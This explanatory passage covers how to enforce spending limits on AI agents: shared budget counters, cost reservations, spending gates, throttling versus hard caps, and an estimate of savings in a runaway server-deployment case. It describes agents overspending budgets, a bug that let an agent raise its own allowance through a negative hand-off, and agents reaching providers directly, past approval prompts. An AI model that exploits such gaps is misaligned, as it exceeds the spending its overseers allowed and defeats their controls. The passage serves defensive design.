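In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, mostly to show that the problem recurs across frameworks. The collection doesn't estimate how common the problem is. Khan also reproduced it with several agents sharing a budget. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials when a Python counter without a lock tracked it, and in none when the counter had a proper lock.

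Microsoft found a similar bug in TokenOps. A research agent and a summarizing agent shared a $2 budget but ran as separate programs, each with its own record of spending that started at zero. Together they could have spent $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to one shared record.

Enforcing a shared limit is much more effective than showing agents the running total. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the harness enforced the limit, every trial stopped at exactly 20 runs. Average progress on the task did not fall, although five trials are too few to rule out a small drop.

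A company can avoid shared records by giving each of the ten agents $10. Their calls then can't exceed $100 in total, but one agent may run out while the others have money left. *Concordat* splits budgets this way when one agent hands work to another, subtracting the new allowance from the first agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. That version also kept running after the dollar budget reached zero. The developers fixed both faults in the next version.

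### Limits of reservations

Reserving the maximum cost of each call ties up money that agents may never spend. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of a model call. At five times, ten calls that will cost $2 each reserve all of a $100 budget while they run, so the harness refuses an eleventh even though the first ten will cost only $20. A more exact method reserved about the right amount but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

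Reserving money cautiously can also stop a task before it starts. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) describes a task with an initial allowance of 2.5 cents. The program did not run the task because it had to reserve just under 4 cents.

Sometimes the harness gets no record of what a call cost, for example because the connection drops. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, then charges the full amount reserved for the call unless it has a better measurement. It releases the reservation only if the call definitely did not start. This avoids spending the same money twice, but a series of lost replies could use up the recorded budget even if actual spending was lower.

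The guarantee fails if a call costs more than the harness reserved. Khan warns that this can happen with reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output limit may not cover.

Servers are harder to budget for because they have no maximum cost until someone decides when to delete them. The harness can solve this by giving each server a fixed lifetime. If a program deletes a $3-an-hour server after eight hours, the server can cost at most $24, so a $100 budget covers four. That program must keep working even if the agent or harness crashes. Data transfer needs a separate reservation or a bandwidth limit.

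TokenOps shows that a gate can stop a loop caused by a faulty tool. Microsoft gave its research agent a search tool that returned real results with text cut off and prices masked, so the agent kept searching. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from what it had. It then limited the length of the next reply, and halted the run when the agent reached the budget cap.

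Across 27 scored trials in other settings, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct, which Microsoft says its system cannot judge. The trials measured only token costs, so they don't show how well a gate would control server costs.

### Limits that did not hold

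A prepaid balance is normally a firm limit because the service stops when the money runs out. But Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set his to refill by $1,000 whenever it was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins checked his phone at dinner one weekend in the summer of 2026 and found that a coding session had cost $1,000.

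Jenkins blamed the agent's mistakes and his own habit of chatting with it until the work drifted. His case shows that an automatic refill removes the limit set by a prepaid balance, but it does not show a runaway loop, because he was directing the session for at least part of the time. He started with a balance of $1,000, and each refill let him lose another $1,000. He had set no maximum number of refills. Many of his employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself. Albergotti's $5 purchases also had no maximum number.

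dev112, whose July 2026 bill reached $812.47 despite a $600 spending limit, had more protection. The organization's account also had alerts at 80% and 100% of the limit and a $600 monthly maximum on automatic recharges. Three recharges totalling $329.25 went through during the incident. dev112 concluded that the limits had acted as notifications, but did not call this a malfunction because outsiders can't see how OpenAI applies them.

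The agent had access to a credential that could incur charges, and it could use that credential without separate permission to spend. dev112 pointed out that approval prompts in the agent's main program would not have helped, because the charges did not pass through it. A spending gate has the same weakness if the agent can reach the provider without going through the harness. The gate should therefore hold the only usable key, or the provider should enforce a budget for each key.

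### When a limit does harm

A limit can stop a legitimate job halfway. Suppose an agent is moving a shop to a new server. It takes the old site offline, creates the server and starts copying the files, and then the limit blocks the next call. The shop is now offline, and its owner is paying for an idle server. Reserving the cost of the whole job at the start would prevent this, as would a rule that the agent may not take down the old site until the new one works. Any limit should still allow deletions, or it will prevent the agent from cleaning up.

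Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run "causes the outage you were trying to avoid". In *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, AWS recommends layered limits per cycle, per task and per day, and suggests throttling an agent as it approaches its daily budget.

Throttling suits heavy but useful work better than it suits a loop. Halving the speed of the agent that creates a server every five minutes would cut the first day's bill from about $10,400 to about $5,200, but the agent would keep creating servers. AWS makes the same distinction and recommends cutoffs for runaway sessions. A daily limit is especially useful against a restart rule, since each run and each cycle may look normal on its own.

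### The argument over hard caps

The large cloud providers do not impose a universal hard cap, a limit at which every paid service in an account stops. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* advises customers to favour throttling and approvals over "binary shutdown" so that their agents can keep completing tasks. AWS does not offer this as the reason for its own policy, but the same concern applies to whole accounts, since a shop that goes offline on its busiest day could lose far more than the cap saves.

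Refusing new orders doesn't end the charges for servers already running or for stored data. To stop all charges, the provider would have to shut down the servers and delete the data, which the customer might never recover. The provider also can't apply an exact dollar limit while its cost data is up to a day old.

Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, argued in a comment quoted by InfoQ that a company devoted to its customers would make billing at least "semi realtime". Google's estimates for Gemini arrive within 20 to 40 minutes, which suggests that shorter billing delays are possible for some services.

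A cap on new resources may not need billing data, because the provider knows a server's hourly price when it accepts the order. Quotas already let the provider refuse orders immediately, and it could let customers set a maximum hourly cost that works the same way. This cap would not cover traffic or other charges that depend on later use, but it would stop an agent from ordering hundreds of servers, and the provider would not have to delete anything.

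The risk of outages is a good reason not to force a complete shutdown on every customer, but a weak reason not to offer the option. A hobbyist might want everything to stop once spending reaches $50, while a shop might want to block only new orders from its agents.

Cloud providers already offer some of the controls needed to stop a loop from outside the model, such as Google Cloud's spend-cap budgets and the automatic policies in AWS Budgets. AWS's AgentCore Policy can block an agent's tool calls before they run if the calls pass through AWS's gateway. In a guide for Azure, Microsoft describes a budget threshold that triggers a script to disable the Azure OpenAI API. Someone must run a separate script to restore access. Microsoft writes that this setup stops costs "immediately", but the first script cannot start until Azure's delayed cost data reaches the threshold.

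### What each control might have saved in the DN42 case

The DN42 operator's account allows a rough estimate. Suppose the agent deployed the same five-server template 35 times at equal intervals over 24 hours, about once every 41 minutes, and each server cost $3 an hour. The servers would have cost $6,480 in total, close to the reported $6,531.30. Each estimate below adds one control and, unless stated otherwise, assumes that the remaining servers ran until the end of the day.

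| Control | Estimated loss | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown based on billing data | $6,480 | cost data takes the full 24 hours |
| Repeated-action test that refuses the third deployment | $710 | identical arguments; no saving if the names changed |
| Circuit breaker after three failures | $1,050 | the tool reported failures; no saving if it reported success |
| Alert on the second stack | $50 or $910 | the operator deletes everything one hour or eight hours later |
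| Ban on servers above 5 cents an hour | $108 | the agent orders the same number of servers |
| Quota that allows five of the large servers | $360 | none |
| Approval for each stack | $360 | the operator approves only the first |
| Spending gate with a $500 budget | $360 | the harness reserves 24 hours for each server and then deletes it |

The quota is the most dependable of these controls because it works even when the operator is asleep or the tool reports inaccurately. If the quota had still been five servers, combining it with the ban on large servers would have limited server costs to about $6.

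These savings depend on the operator being right that duplicate resources caused the bill. If much of it came from data transfer, the quota would have saved far less. At the prices assumed earlier, five servers sending at full speed could have added $2,250 an hour without the agent ordering a sixth.
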